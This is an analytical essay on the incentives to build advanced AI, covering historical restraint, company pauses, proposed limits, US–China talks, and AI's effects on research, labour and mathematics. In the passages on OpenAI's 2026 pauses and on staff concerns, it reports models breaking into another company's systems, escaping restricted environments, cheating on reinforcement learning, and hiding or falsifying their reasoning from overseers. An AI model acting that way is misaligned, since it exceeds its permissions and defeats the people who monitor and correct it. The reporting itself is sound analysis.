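People have held back from some technologies despite having reasons to use them. Dolly the sheep, born in 1996, was the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, and Chinese scientists announced cloned monkeys in 2018. Yet nobody has shown that a cloned human baby exists. Dozens of countries ban human reproductive cloning, but the United States has no federal law against it, so legal bans can't fully explain the restraint.

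The incentive to clone people is weak. Most couples who need help to have a child can turn to other treatments, and Dolly the sheep was the only live birth from 277 attempts, a failure rate that no responsible doctor would accept in people. A scientist who cloned a baby would probably face disgrace. People gave up human cloning, which had few potential customers, but companies still clone horses and dogs for owners who will pay. AI has far more customers, and a researcher who builds the most capable model can expect admiration and a large salary.

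Biological weapons are closer to AI because states wanted them for military advantage. In 1969 President Nixon ended the American programme to develop them for attack, and a treaty opened for signature in 1972 banned them altogether. The United States gave up little, because it already had nuclear weapons, and germs act slowly and can infect the army that releases them. It also did not want to show poorer countries a cheap way to kill large numbers of people.

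The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own biological weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 an accidental release of anthrax in the city of Sverdlovsk killed at least 66. Russia's president did not admit the programme until 1992. An AI treaty could fail in the same way, because a laboratory that does peaceful work can also hide forbidden work. But the largest AI projects need enormous data centres, which are harder to hide than equipment for growing bacteria.

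Biologists came closer to pausing genetic engineering than to banning it. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers met at Asilomar in California the next year to discuss precautions, the American government issued guidelines in 1976, and the work continued. The pause had a clear purpose and involved few laboratories, many of which relied on the same public funders. AI companies, by contrast, have private money and would lose customers by waiting.

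With cloning and germ warfare, people gave up something they could do without, usually because they had a substitute. Two cases can't prove much, but they suggest that people would find it easier to give up superintelligence if less general AI could do most of what they wanted.

Unlike cloning, advanced AI also depends on a very narrow supply chain. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. A handful of governments acting together could probably stop the largest projects today. They are unwilling to do so, at least for now, but that could change.

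### Inevitability as an excuse

If someone will build more capable AI regardless, no particular builder seems responsible for it. Chan and colleagues discuss this objection to their own forecast. Critics call such forecasts "techno-deterministic", meaning that they treat technology as developing by itself and driving changes in society. The critics say this view relieves developers of responsibility and removes any reason to regulate or stop them.

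Chan and colleagues acknowledge the danger but deny that they add to it. They argue that a person can campaign to ban some kinds of AI while also studying how to reduce the harm if the campaign fails. They concede that such studies might make the technology seem inevitable, but think careful wording can largely prevent this.

That is a fair defence of people who study the harms, but a weaker one of people who build the systems. An insurer can predict about 40,000 deaths on American roads next year without excusing any drunk driver. Likewise, a company's prediction that others will build a system doesn't excuse its own decision to build it. The claim that someone else would have built it is also hard to reconcile with companies telling recruits and investors that their own work makes a great difference. A company's choice matters if its withdrawal would delay a dangerous system by even six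 months.

Believing the argument can also help make its conclusion true. One of its premises is that nobody able to stop AI is willing to, and a government that believes the effort is hopeless will not be willing. We therefore can't use the argument to show that governments shouldn't try, since it already assumes they won't.

### A pause by one company

OpenAI stopped part of its work twice in 2026. In July its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August it concluded that its forthcoming model Astra might be capable enough at cyberattacks to reach the "critical" level in its safety rules. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.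 It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer.

Engineers used the time to isolate training computers more strictly from the internet and to extend automatic monitoring. The monitoring took about 20% as much computing power as the work it checked. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research".

The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October without internet access. During the pause OpenAI also delayed a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at finishing tasks. Beaumont's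 *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". By mid-November OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Astra.

These pauses are good evidence against the claim that competition makes it impossible for a company to stop. OpenAI paused without a law or a deal with its rivals, and its next Astra model was still one of the two highest-ranked on Epoch AI's index. But both pauses were short and partial, and OpenAI itself decided when its safeguards were good enough to end them. METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in the company's internal systems. OpenAI said it had repaired those affecting its main safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the repairs.

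OpenAI also had financial reasons to pause, so a company that cared only about money could have made the same decision. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any of them might sue or take their business elsewhere.

Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused to add safety measures while others carried on without them. This could well be true, but it is also convenient for a company to believe, and any developer could say it about the others.

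Some staff think the companies should go further. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest models can be released safely. Reinforcement learning can reward a model for cheating if cheating earns a higher score. Researchers also said that some of the most advanced models hide their reasoning, or write a misleading version of it for the people checking them. Some insiders think these problems can be fixed, while others want to stop training new models. The sources were anonymous, and we can't tell from their number what share of the staff agrees with them.

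OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even to its own disadvantage. Some people favour keeping the strongest models inside the companies and selling only products built with them. That would end public access to those models, but companies would still have an incentive to build them, because a model that does research for its owner is valuable even if no outsider uses it. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe."

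A company can pause without its rivals' agreement if its leaders expect that continuing would hurt it more than waiting. Heavier fines for break-ins, customers who leave after an incident and engineers who threaten to resign would all make continuing less attractive. But the harm from waiting grows every week as competitors catch up, so these incentives can support a pause of weeks or months much more easily than one of years.

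### A slower pace for every company

A company doesn't lose customers to its rivals if they all slow down together. In September Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with other laboratories, though Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes the laboratories might struggle to agree. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has written that no laboratory has solved alignment (making AI behave as intended) and monitoring well enough to continue responsibly "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until shared safety standards exist.

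Companies that agree to a limit need a way to measure it. In November Pachocki proposed industry-wide limits that would use perplexity as the shared measure, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports. Perplexity measures how much a text surprises a model. If the model gives the *n* words that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

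$$P = (p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n)^{-1/n}$$

For two words with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4, the same as for a choice between four equally likely words each time. More capable models generally predict text better and so have lower perplexity. An agreement could therefore forbid models with a perplexity below a certain level on a chosen text.

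Inspectors could check a model's perplexity far more easily than a promise to be careful. They would have to keep the test text secret, or a company could train its model on it. More seriously, reinforcement learning can make a model much better at mathematics or hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A limit on perplexity alone would therefore leave companies free to compete in one of the ways that most worry their staff.

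A government could enforce a limit, and the US government already has some control over model releases. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes how this came about. In June an executive order set up a voluntary arrangement for officials to see leading models up to 30 days before release, and stated that no licence was required. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI restricted the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A company that has seen a competitor forced to withdraw its models has good reason to treat a request as an order.

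This control applies more to what companies sell than to what they train, so it would not by itself slow the work inside their laboratories. President Trump also seems uninterested in extending it. After meeting Xi Jinping in September, he said he would leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is" (Jordan Mills, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, 2026).

For every company to slow down, each would have to believe that the others were doing the same. That would require inspections, an exemption from antitrust law, and penalties larger than the profit from cheating. Investors would also have to accept slower growth. Anthropic has promised to buy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing power, and it would still have to pay for it during a slowdown. The company would need to earn more from its existing models or persuade its suppliers to wait. Unless Chinese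 companies joined, the American ones could slow down only until they had used up their lead.

### A lasting halt

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which Anthony Aguirre co-founded, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. The ban would be permanent only if these conditions were never met. More than 100,000 people have signed the statement, including Geoffrey Hinton.

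The institute also commissioned a poll of 2,000 American adults, in which 64% thought superhuman AI should be developed only once it was proven safe and controllable, or never. Only 5% supported fast development with little regulation. The institute was campaigning for a ban, and people can tell a pollster they favour one without considering what they might have to give up. But the gap is so large that different wording would be unlikely to reverse it. This suggests that public enthusiasm for superintelligence is not the main obstacle to a ban. Voters could still care more about prices or health care than about superintelligence, and re-elect politicians who do nothing about it.

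A lasting halt would require the participation of at least the United States and China. At their September summit in Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to hold talks on AI in November, but *China and the US agree* (Wu, 2026) reports no major breakthroughs. The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026). If officials use that term even for ordinary chatbots, a treaty banning superintelligence will have to define it carefully.

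Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how this will work. The understanding covers how armies use AI and leaves both countries free to build whatever AI they like.

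These steps may still be useful. In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline. It limited no weapons, but that August they signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests, and in 1972 they agreed to limit their missiles. But both countries kept thousands of nuclear weapons, and neither had to give up a technology that its companies were selling to the public.

A lasting halt would also have to hold as costs fall. Suppose better chips and methods halve the cost of building a given system every year. A project that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1 million in ten years, and a university department or a rich enthusiast could afford it. People could again pursue the work out of curiosity alone, which isn't enough to get a large data centre funded now. Banning the research itself would slow the fall in costs, but governments would then have to monitor many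 small laboratories as well as a few enormous data centres.

The incentives to build would therefore have to stay weak for decades. Companies would have to expect no legal market for a banned system, and engineers would have to expect disgrace instead of fame, as they would for cloning a child. Narrower AI that could find drugs and keep accounts would reduce the benefits everyone else lost under the ban. The military incentive would be the hardest to remove, because a government that thought superintelligence could defeat any army would want to be nearly certain that no rival was building it in secret.

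## How these incentives steer AI research

The incentives to build general-purpose AI affect who does AI research, which methods researchers try, how much they publish, and possibly whether the results replace workers or help them. This influence is hard to measure because a change that suits companies may also have happened for scientific reasons.

### From universities to companies

Companies can offer AI researchers more money and far more computing power than universities can. In 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that about 70% of people with new AI doctorates took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004.

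Companies now own most of the computing power used for AI. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimated that their share of the world's AI supercomputing performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* reported that companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, up from about 60% the year before. The US National Science Foundation had roughly $9 billion in 2024 for all the sciences it supports, while four companies planned capital spending of about 80 times that amount for 2026.

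Some of this shift would probably have happened without a rush towards general AI. Aircraft and computer chips also moved from small laboratories to large firms once people knew how to make them and customers wanted them. The number of graduates who stay in universities can also grow even as a larger share leaves. If the number of people earning doctorates rises from 100 to 300 while the share going to companies rises from 20% to 70%, the number who remain rises from 80 to 90. But university researchers still can't train a leading model, so companies decide which questions about such models get studied by building one.

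Companies have begun to lend universities some of the resources they lack. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* offered 100,000 researchers free access. OpenAI wrote that the benefits of advanced AI "should not be concentrated in a few companies and well-resourced labs". The first wave brought more than 13,000 applications, for up to 65,000 people, and OpenAI held a lottery for the first 10,000 places. In November, OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists* raised the planned total to 200,000. This access helps a biologist who wants to analyse data much more than a computer scientist who wants to change how a model learns, and it makes both depend on a company that can end the offer.

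The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), by mathematicians and other scholars, called for public investment in computing as an alternative to companies' systems, according to The Next Web. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration.

### Fewer kinds of AI

A company that has spent billions on data centres for large language models gains most from research that makes those models better. Students who want jobs there learn the methods it uses, so a professor with an unrelated idea may struggle to recruit them. The professor may also struggle to test the idea fairly against the established method, which has had far more money spent on it.

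*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) analyzed 1.8 million scientific papers and found that the variety of topics in AI research had stopped growing in the years before the study. Research involving companies was less varied than purely academic research but more influential, and it concentrated on deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computing power. The data end before the chatbot boom, which has probably increased this concentration.

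Researchers may simply have converged on what works. Richard Sutton argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that use more computing power have repeatedly beaten attempts to build human knowledge into machines. Timothy Gowers, a mathematician and Fields medallist, has experienced this. His group in Cambridge studied how people prove interesting theorems so that it could teach computers to do the same. Gowers (2026) writes in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* that one of the main reasons for this work has disappeared, because language models can now prove such theorems without the group's insights. This change did not require a cut to his funding.

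The success of a research approach depends partly on the available hardware. Sara Hooker called this "the hardware lottery" in a 2020 essay of that name. Neural networks succeeded partly because of chips made for video games. Manufacturers now design chips specifically for neural networks, so a different approach has to run on those chips and might do worse even if it would have done better on hardware designed for it.

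Funding also affects research that nobody expects to produce a better model. Gowers still thinks it valuable to understand how people find proofs, even if a machine can find them another way. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite a researcher who knew of no grant offered in 2023 for studying consciousness in AI. One person's knowledge is weak evidence, but the example fits what they say about definitions. If a field defines its goal by what a machine can do, research on what happens inside the machine seems less relevant and attracts less investment.

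### Keeping methods secret

Suppose a researcher finds a way to cut the cost of a $1 billion training run by 10%. If her company keeps the method secret, it saves $100 million on each run of that size while its rivals still pay the full price. At a university she would get little credit for the discovery until she published it.

In 2017 Google published the design of the transformer, which today's language models rely on. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, training data or training method. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back generative AI papers for six months if it considered them strategic. The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a yearly academic assessment of what AI developers disclose, gave companies an average of 58 points out of 100 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025, though some of the drop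 may reflect changes in the questions.

OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons for withholding details about GPT-4. The safety concern could be sincere, since explaining in detail how the model was built would also help people who wanted one without safeguards. Ordinary scientific delays also slow publication. Scientific American reports that Google DeepMind took more than a year to publish the methods behind AlphaProof, a system that solved three hard competition problems in 2024. The mathematician Jim Portegies blames "a lot of commercial interest" for such secrecy, but peer review in mathematics often takes a year by itself.

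Competition can also encourage openness. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights and training method of its R1 model in 2025. A company that is behind may gain attention, staff and outside help by publishing, and it gives away less than the leader would. So companies will probably keep secret mainly the methods that give them a lead, which are often the ones other scientists most want to examine.

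### How much effort goes into safety

Companies have too little reason to prevent harm to people who aren't their customers, so we expect them to spend too little on safety research. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated that about 2% of AI research articles between 2017 and 2022 were about safety. In July 2023, OpenAI promised to give a new safety team 20% of the computing power the company had already secured, spread over four years. Fortune reported the following May that the team had never received anything close to this.

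Neither figure shows how much safety research there should be. Companies don't publish everything they do, and a field with few good ideas can't use unlimited funds. It is also hard to say which research counts as safety research. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) used a technique developed partly for safety, in which a model learns from human ratings of its answers. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of an ordinary model more than 100 times its size. Companies then invested heavily in the technique because it helped make ChatGPT a product people wanted.

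Safety research that also improves the product can pay for itself. Accidents can also increase spending on safety, as when OpenAI extended its monitoring after the break-in at Hugging Face.

### Two ways to save labour

In *The Wrong Kind of AI?* (2019), Acemoglu and his fellow economist Pascual Restrepo argue that companies put too much effort into AI that replaces workers. They distinguish three effects of new technology:

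- Machines take over tasks, which lowers the demand for labour.
- Cheaper production makes people richer, so they buy more and employers need more labour for the remaining tasks.
- Some inventions create new tasks for people, such as maintaining the machines or offering services that were previously impossible.

Automation hurts wages most when it is just good enough for firms to adopt but saves them little. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so" automation. Automatic telephone menus may be an example, because they displace operators without making anyone much richer, so the gain is too small to make up for the lost work. As an alternative, Acemoglu and Restrepo describe software that would show teachers which pupils were struggling with which ideas. Schools could then offer more individual teaching, and might need more teachers to do it.

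One cause of the imbalance is tax. Let *w* be a worker's yearly pay and *m* the yearly cost of a machine that does the same job. If the tax rates on them are *t*ₗ and *t*ₖ, a firm that wants to save money replaces the worker when

$$m(1+t_k) < w(1+t_l)$$

In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Acemoglu, Restrepo and Andrea Manera estimate that the United States taxes labour at 25% or more, and software and equipment at about 5% since a 2017 reform. At those rates, a worker paid $40,000 a year costs her employer $50,000, while a machine that costs $43,000 a year before tax costs the employer $45,150. The employer saves $4,850 a year by switching to the machine, even though it costs $3,000 more than the worker before tax.

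Pay can have the same effect. An employer may pay a worker $40,000, because of a union agreement or to keep staff who would otherwise leave, when she could produce only $30,000 worth of goods in her next-best job. Ignoring taxes, replacing her with a $35,000 machine saves the employer $5,000. The worker loses $10,000, so together they are $5,000 worse off. The loss is larger if she doesn't find the next-best job soon.

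Software that assists workers gets the low tax rate too. The tax system still favours replacing workers, because the employer must pay tax on the wages of the person who uses the software. But the difference is smaller than the gap between the 25% and 5% rates.

### The Turing trap

Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, thinks researchers' own aims also steer the field. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed testing a machine by whether it could pass for a person in a written conversation. *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) argues that AI researchers have since put too much effort into imitating people. A machine that does what a person does can replace that person, which weakens their bargaining power and eventually their political influence. People who have lost both can't easily force a change of direction, which is the trap in the title.

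Imitating human work is an attractive aim for practical reasons, even if no one wants fewer jobs. People have already produced billions of examples from which a machine can learn, and researchers can judge their success by comparing the machine's score with a human's. A manager can fit a machine that imitates a clerk into an existing office more easily than she can redesign the office around a new ability.

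Brynjolfsson shows what imitation leaves out by imagining that someone in ancient Greece had automated every job of the time. The Greeks could have had all the pottery and clothing they wanted without working, but no vaccines or aeroplanes. Most of the rise in living standards since then has come from new things rather than from making the old ones with less labour.

Results in mathematics have weakened part of this argument. Language models first learned by imitating human writing, but they have since solved problems that no mathematician had been able to solve, so a machine trained on human work can do new things. People could still lose bargaining power, though, because a machine that surpasses them at a task can replace them at least as easily as one that equals them.

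Three other economists, Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, object that the two kinds of AI are hard to tell apart. In *Do we want less automation?* (2023) they point out that a machine that replaces one person's skill may help many others who lack it. London taxi drivers spend years memorising the streets. Satellite navigation automated that knowledge, which hurt those drivers but let many more people earn a living by driving. Taxing navigation software as automation would have protected the taxi drivers but hurt the other drivers.

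### Does AI in use replace or assist?

Anthropic's *Economic Index* gives some evidence of how people use AI. Its researchers use Claude to sort samples of conversations into "automation", where the user hands over a task, and "augmentation", where the user works on it with Claude or tries to learn something. In the first report, from February 2025, 57% of conversations were augmentation and 43% were automation. By August, automation was slightly ahead, at 49% to 47%. In November, augmentation led again, at 52% to 45%.

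Firms that connected their own software to Claude used it very differently, with automation making up 77% of their use in August 2025. This fits the view that businesses favour replacement, but the form of access explains at least part of the difference, since a program that sends Claude 10,000 invoices can't discuss them. The categories also don't show what happened to anyone's job, such as whether an accountant who handed over her invoices spent the time advising clients or lost her post.

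Payroll records are more direct evidence. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used data on millions of American workers and found that, since late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs. The falls were concentrated in work that AI tends to automate, while employment of young people held up in work that it mostly assists. The researchers tried to allow for other causes, but some of the fall may still have come from technology firms hiring too many people during the pandemic and then facing higher interest rates.

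*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found no such effect in Denmark. The study linked surveys of 25,000 workers to official records and found no significant change in earnings or hours in any of 11 exposed occupations. Both studies cover a period before AI agents could reliably finish long tasks, so they provide little evidence about what firms are doing in late 2026.

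Scientists still seem to use AI mostly as an assistant. OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier* surveyed more than 1,800 scientists who use ChatGPT and found that 68% had used it to develop research ideas, and that respondents stayed involved after delegating a task. These results call for caution because OpenAI makes ChatGPT and surveyed people who already used it. Overall, the evidence supports a weaker claim than the economists': businesses automate when they can, but people also pay for assistance, and many companies have done well by selling it.

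### Mathematics and the famous problems

Unsolved mathematical problems are excellent tests of AI because the model can't have seen the answers in its training data, a computer can check the proofs, and newspapers report the results. Understanding lacks these advantages because no program can score it. A company that wants to show off its model therefore has a strong incentive to solve famous problems but little to explain the solutions well.

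On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal declared that AI companies' push to solve problems as a benchmark was harming mathematics. Terence Tao, one of the 25, published the declaration on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). Tao had long encouraged mathematicians to use AI. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that he had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier.

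The medallists accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but they described solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. When people solved a famous problem, they usually had to invent new methods, which others then discussed and simplified until students could learn them. A machine can produce the proof without the rest. The medallists feared that the mass production of true-or-false answers would "destroy fertile ground". They also complained of rushed announcements that failed to cite earlier work, and warned that other scientific and creative professions faced the same danger.

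Gowers gives an example of what people learn from a problem they don't solve. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and began playing with the differences between cubes. The cubes 0, 1, 8, 27 and 64 differ by 1, 7, 19 and 37. Those numbers differ by 6, 12 and 18, which differ by 6. He found a similar pattern for every power. It didn't prove the theorem, but he understood the subject much better when he met it later. If a machine had already settled the question, he might never have tried.

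Even so, Gowers didn't sign. Some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding because it helps them do so, while others mainly want to understand and value solving problems because it helps them understand. To him, the declaration seems to imply that a large group of mathematicians, himself included, have the wrong temperament. He agrees that mathematics faces a crisis, and he worries that the crisis will divide mathematicians bitterly.

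Universities may share the blame. In one of Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), the postdoctoral researcher M. Levent Doğan finds it unsurprising that companies have commercial aims, and points out that universities have long judged mathematicians by their lists of publications. It would be strange, he writes, to reward output for decades and then "blame machines for becoming extraordinarily efficient at producing it". If he is right, companies have exposed a poor incentive that mathematicians created for themselves. Both explanations could be true, but the remedies differ, since departments could change how they hire without waiting for OpenAI to act.

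### The companies' case

In the other response, Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that the medallists' objections "will not age well". Mathematicians already rely on theorems they have never fully understood, and on proofs too long for any one person to take in. In his view, mathematicians can work together to interpret what an AI produces, much as they do with difficult human work, and may have to think harder about what is worth understanding. He compares the skill of solving famous problems to that of finding longitude at sea, which satellites made unnecessary.

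That comparison works only when people want the answer itself. A ship's captain needs to know where the ship is and doesn't care how the position is found. Few people need to know whether an idealised fluid can reach infinite speed, and mathematicians worked on that question largely for what they would learn along the way. Nguyen's argument is stronger for theorems that engineers or other scientists can use. OpenAI makes a similar point in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. It reports that the model has resolved more than 100 long-standing problems and says that discoveries in mathematics "may result in a wide range of applications".

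OpenAI also changed how it releases results. After the declaration, it approached several mathematicians about an advisory board, and they set up an independent one, AGMAI. Its nine members include Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten. Martin Hairer, who had also signed the declaration, says in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026) that the members are unpaid and free to criticise the company in public.

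On 6 October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large set of results, with rules for correcting the papers and their citations, and said that the company had drawn on the group's advice. The Association for Human Mathematics, founded that September, pointed out in its *Statements* (2026) that this advice had begun by asking companies not to test advanced problems on their internal models at all. It called the release of more than 700 files "a demonstration of power". Ten days later OpenAI pledged $5 million to a mathematics foundation, according to Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026). At its November rate, the company's revenue is more than $5 million an hour.

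Later that month OpenAI announced three more discoveries in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. It called its manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them. OpenAI thereby conceded the medallists' point that proving a result does not yet mean understanding it. But the advisory group objected to the arrangement. In a passage shared by the mathematics blogger theHigherGeometer (2026), it said everyone should have the same access and there was no scientific reason for further delay. OpenAI had followed advice about how to present its results more readily than advice to stop producing them, which would have meant giving up much more.

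Six days before the declaration, Tao (2026) suggested that companies compete to announce new mathematical insights instead of solutions. This would bring the companies' incentives closer to what mathematicians want. But someone would have to judge which insights were new and important, and their judgment would be slower and easier to dispute than a computer's check of a proof.

### Should AGI be the goal?

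In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Borhane Blili-Hamelin and 15 colleagues, including Google's former AI ethics lead Margaret Mitchell, argue that AGI is a poor goal for the field. They say that people who claim to want AGI seem to agree when they want different things, and that a vague goal encourages bad science because nobody can say what would count as failure. They also warn that a goal may become popular because it attracts money and attention, whatever its merits, and that researchers who promise a system that does everything can put off deciding what it should do and how to test it.

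They recommend more specific goals, a variety of goals, and a say for more of the people AI will affect. In the Taipei Times, the columnist Parmy Olson gives examples of specific goals, such as reducing errors in medical diagnosis by 30% or improving pupils' proficiency in mathematics by 15%. Anyone could check whether a project had met them. Olson also sees no evidence that the first company to build AGI would know how to cure cancer, and thinks it would more likely raise its prices.

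Many researchers share the doubts. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, for its *2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*. Of these, 77% said designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit was a higher priority than pursuing AGI directly. But about 70% opposed the idea of halting AGI research until people could fully control such systems.

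In the same survey, 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. That prediction looks worse now, although companies have since added new training methods as well as computing power. The answer about priorities depends less on forecasts, because a person can expect AGI soon and still think it is a bad goal. But the respondents were volunteers and mostly worked at universities, which have lost people and influence to the companies that pursue AGI.

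### What general systems have done for science

Defenders of general AI research can reply that it has produced better scientific tools than narrower aims did. The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, allows a fairly direct comparison. In 2024 AlphaProof and a companion program for geometry scored 28 points out of 42, but people had to translate the problems into a formal language first, and one solution took about three days. In 2025 general language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind read the problems in ordinary English and scored 35 points within the contestants' time limit.

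AI research has also moved toward general-purpose systems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that by April 2026, long conversations with ordinary chatbots had led mathematicians to new proof strategies. Live Science's *'Predatory behavior'* reports that within a year AI had helped solve dozens of the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. No project to build a theorem-proving machine had achieved nearly as much.

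Commercial incentives help explain how mathematicians got a powerful theorem prover. No government would have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on a machine for proving theorems, but companies spent that much on systems that write software and answer customers, and the prover was a by-product. A plan to reduce diagnostic errors by 30% would be easier to evaluate than a plan to build AGI, but it would have attracted funding for a much smaller computer.

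Narrower projects have also had successes, however. AlphaFold 2, for example, cost a tiny fraction of what a leading language model now costs. Even in mathematics, general models rely on narrow programs to check their proofs. We don't know what researchers would have achieved if a tenth of the money had gone to specific problems in medicine or energy, because nobody tried it on that scale. In mathematics, general systems have clearly served science better than the narrow projects that people actually funded, but the comparison is much closer in biology, where progress often depends on measurements that no model can supply.
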